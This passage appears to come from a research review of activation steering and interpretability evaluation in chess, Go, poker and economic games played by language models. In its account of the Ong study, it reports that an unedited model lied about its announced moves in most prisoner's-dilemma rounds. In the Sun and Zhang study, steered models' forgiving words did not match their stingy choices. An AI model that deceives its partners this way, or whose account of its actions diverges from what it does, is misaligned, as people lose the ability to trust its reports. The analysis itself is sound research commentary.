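Exact rules also make it possible to measure how well interpretability methods work. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text is hard to grade because nobody has a complete list of the features it should find. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* proposed in 2024 that board games could supply one. Its main list for chess has 768 properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and a second list covers strategic properties such as pins. An autoencoder's coverage of a list G is

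coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F₁(fᵢ, g)

Here fᵢ is a feature, which counts as "on" above a chosen fraction of its maximum activity, and g is a property on the list. The F₁ score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if most positions where the feature is on have the property, and the feature is on in most positions that have the property. The formula averages the best feature's score for each property over all the properties.

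A second measure, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find features that indicate some property of the board correctly at least 95% of the time. It then tests how well those features together recover the board in another 1,000 games. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of chess and Othello. On these measures, their new training method did about as well as an existing one that needs more computation.

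The scores depend on which properties the researchers thought to list, as the paper acknowledges. An autoencoder might score badly because the model represents the board in a way nobody anticipated. Both measures test whether features identify properties, but not whether editing with them works. Full games could test whether an edit changes the results as the feature's label predicts, but no one seems to have tried this.

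Engine grades can also fail when an adversary is at work. KataGo's value head predicted an almost certain win in the games KataGo was about to lose to the ring attack. The game's final result is still exact, so it is the safer measure when the opponent is looking for weaknesses.

### What chess and Go leave out

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so under perfect play the value of a position doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in other positions. In poker it does, because the opponent uses the agent's habits to guess its hidden cards.

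Suppose a poker player is dealt a certain winner half the time and a certain loser the other half. The player can bet the size of the pot, and the opponent must then call or fold. The best strategy is to bet every winning hand and bluff with half of the losing ones. The table compares the average winnings, as a share of the pot, from this strategy and from an edited version that never bluffs.

| Player's strategy | Opponent calls half of all bets | Opponent always folds |
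|---|---|---|
| Bluffs with half of the losing hands | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Never bluffs | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The opponent's optimal strategy in this game is to call half of all bets, and against that strategy, an edit that stops the player from bluffing doesn't reduce the player's winnings. But an opponent who notices that the bluffs have stopped can fold to every bet and cut those winnings by a third. A test that scored each hand separately against optimal play would miss this weakness. Chess and Go can't show whether an edit creates this kind of problem.

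Because chess and Go are zero-sum, the players also have nothing to negotiate. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language models playing Among Us, in which players do tasks, talk in meetings and try to eject the impostors. In such a game, an edit could change the result through what the agent says, even if its other actions stay the same. Chess also limits what can go wrong, because an edited Leela may play terribly but can only choose from legal moves, which the experimenter can list in advance.

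The networks are different too. Leela and Karvonen's models were trained only on chess, and Karvonen's are much smaller than the language models in the experiments below, which have 2 to 70 billion parameters. A vector that works well in a single-task network may be a poor guide to how a vector for altruism works in a model trained on much of human writing.

### Persona vectors with a partner who never plays

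In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a general language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, in economic games. They made vectors for altruism, for forgiveness, and for expecting others to be altruistic or forgiving. For the altruism vector, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged either selflessness or self-interest, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers, much as Karvonen made a skill vector from strong and weak games. They added the altruism vector at layer 20 of 28, at strengths from −5 to 5.

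Six games tested altruism. In the dictator game, the model divides $100 with a partner who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the trust game, the money the model sends triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The other three were a prisoner's dilemma, a game about overfishing a shared lake, and an apology game in which the model has cost its partner $100 and chooses how much to repay. The forgiveness tests used eight scenarios, most of which described a partner's past behaviour.

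| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Altruism added | The average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 to $55 at strength 3, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma became more common |
| Altruism added at strength 5 | In the apology game, ratings of the model's altruism tripled, but its payment rose by only half |
| Altruism subtracted | The model became slightly more selfish down to strength −2, but beyond that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose |
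| Forgiveness added | The answers sounded more forgiving in every game, but choices became less forgiving in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games |
| Expectations of others added | The model's predictions of its partner's behaviour shifted more than they did with the vectors for its own behaviour |

In the trust game, the model with strong forgiveness steering wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence but sent only around $30. GPT-4.1-mini, which rated the answers, scored them as highly forgiving. Sun and Zhang noticed the discrepancy only because they also recorded the amounts sent. This is a good argument for board games, where an agent's description of its move doesn't affect the result.

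The partner in these games was only a description in the prompt. Even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters wrote the earlier rounds, so all the experiments were position tests. The lack of a real partner doesn't matter in the dictator game, because the partner has no decision to make, but it matters a great deal in the ultimatum game, where the partner can reject the offer. Suppose an edit raises the model's offer from $30 to $50 out of $100, and every partner accepts $50, so the model keeps $50. If partners would have accepted $30 nine times out of ten, the unedited model would have kept $63 on average, and the edit costs it $13. If they would have accepted $30 only half the time, it would have kept $35 on average, and the edit gains it $15.

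Sun and Zhang leave repeated games and live partners to future work. They also studied only one model, so the odd results for negative steering and forgiveness may be specific to it.

### Steering in repeated games

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, also ran a position test, using sparse autoencoder features to steer the language model Gemma-2B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He measured the probability that the model would defect in the fourth round after each of the 64 possible three-round histories (each round has four possible outcomes). The average probability of defection was 69% when he subtracted a feature associated with "sacrifice" and 22% when he added it.

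This average gives all 64 histories equal weight. In a real game, an agent that rarely defects would rarely reach a history full of its own defections, and which histories occurred would also depend heavily on the partner's choices. The prompt called the two choices "green" and "blue", and features for those words also had large effects, so a feature can change the choice without being related to cooperation.

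In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered a 12-billion-parameter language model towards or away from five personality traits and had it play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against actual partners. In each round, two cooperating players serve one year in prison each, and two defecting players serve three each. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years.

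Against a partner that always defected, the unedited model's median cooperation rate was zero, and steering the model towards agreeableness raised it to 44%. The model serves five years instead of three each time it cooperates with this partner, so at that rate the edit adds almost nine years over ten rounds. But when both players were language models steered towards agreeableness, they served 60% fewer years in total than two unedited models. The same kind of edit therefore did harm against the defector and appeared to help with a steered partner, although the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering only one player.

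The study also shows how a zero-sum score, like the result of a chess game, could mislead. Ong and colleagues calculated a personal score of this kind from the difference between a player's years and the partner's. Agreeable and conscientious players did worst on it but best on the total for both players. A researcher who looked only at the personal score would conclude that agreeableness is simply a weakness.

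The effect of steering on lying varied less. In another version, the players announced their moves before choosing, and the unedited model lied in a median of 70% of rounds. Steering the model toward agreeableness reduced this to zero with a partner programmed to be altruistic and to 10% with a selfish one.

### Bargaining and hidden cards

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered Llama-3.1-8B as it negotiated over second-hand goods with another language model, and compared single replies with longer conversations. In single replies, the edit improved the buyer's price from 0.31% worse than the price in the original dialogue to 0.52% better, a statistically significant difference. In longer conversations, the gain rose from 0.25% to 0.71%, which was not significant (p = 0.28). The edit still affected style in the longer conversations, where expressions of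 gratitude rose from 18% to 51%.

The data are too imprecise to show whether the partner's replies cancelled the financial gain. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for the improvement in longer conversations, which includes both zero and the full 0.83 points found in single replies. Chebrolu and colleagues also describe the steered condition inconsistently, in one place as steering both agents and in another as steering two successive turns. If they steered both the buyer and the seller, we can learn little from the result about how an unedited seller would respond.

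In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied hidden information by steering models' beliefs about their opponents. In simple repeated games with two actions, they pushed the model towards believing that its opponent favoured certain actions. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game, they pushed it towards believing that an opponent held a higher card. They checked whether the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it gave when the belief was true.

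In the simple games this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one of the three models, gpt-oss-20B, stayed near chance. The opponents in the simple games followed a fixed strategy and could not react. The experiments measured the model's choices, not its winnings, so they don't show whether steering helped it play better.

A separate analysis without steering found that the models did not fully use what their activations represented about the opponent. In the simple games, a probe read the opponent's strategy from the activations, and the best action against that strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of cases. Jiao and colleagues found something similar in the chess model Maia-2, whose activations contained better moves than it played at low ratings. This is some evidence that the gap between what a network represents and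 what it does is not limited to chess.

A live language-model partner might react to an edit more quickly than Stockfish does. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that unedited models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies adapted rapidly when an opponent changed its strategy during the game. None of these studies trained a partner to exploit a steered agent, although researchers have trained adversaries to exploit unedited Go programs. No one seems to have published a steering experiment in Diplomacy, where players negotiate and form alliances.

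### What carries over

The effect of an edit very probably depends on the opponent outside board games too. This follows for any game in which the other player's choices affect the result, and Ong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with it.

The gap between position tests and full runs should also carry over to language-model agents, and could be wider because an agent may take many steps and its earlier words become part of its later input. *ASA* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, warns that later layers can weaken an injected signal so that it never changes the agent's overall behaviour. Yet researchers often test such edits on single decisions. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes work that reliably switched an agent's choice between two tools, but on single-turn menus.

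Minimax guarantees do not carry over to games with shared interests. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that always defects never serves more than three years in a round, while one that cooperates may serve five, so always defecting gives the best guarantee. But two agents that always defect serve three years each per round when they could have served one. Choosing edits by their worst case alone would favour those that destroy cooperation. The guarantees do hold in two-player poker, which is zero-sum despite its hidden cards, but they fail with three players.

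Engine-based scoring does not carry over either, except to games small enough to solve. In a two-action game against a known strategy, a researcher can calculate the best action exactly. No comparable method exists for an open-ended negotiation, and the forgiveness results show that using a language model as the judge is risky.

Board games are therefore more useful for evaluating test methods than for predicting what a particular edit will do elsewhere. Go provides exact results and allows thousands of repeated games, so if a test still misses a known weakness in an edited Go program, there is little reason to trust it in a negotiation. A test that succeeds in Go could still fail in a negotiation, because the weakness might lie in what the agent says or in what its habits reveal.
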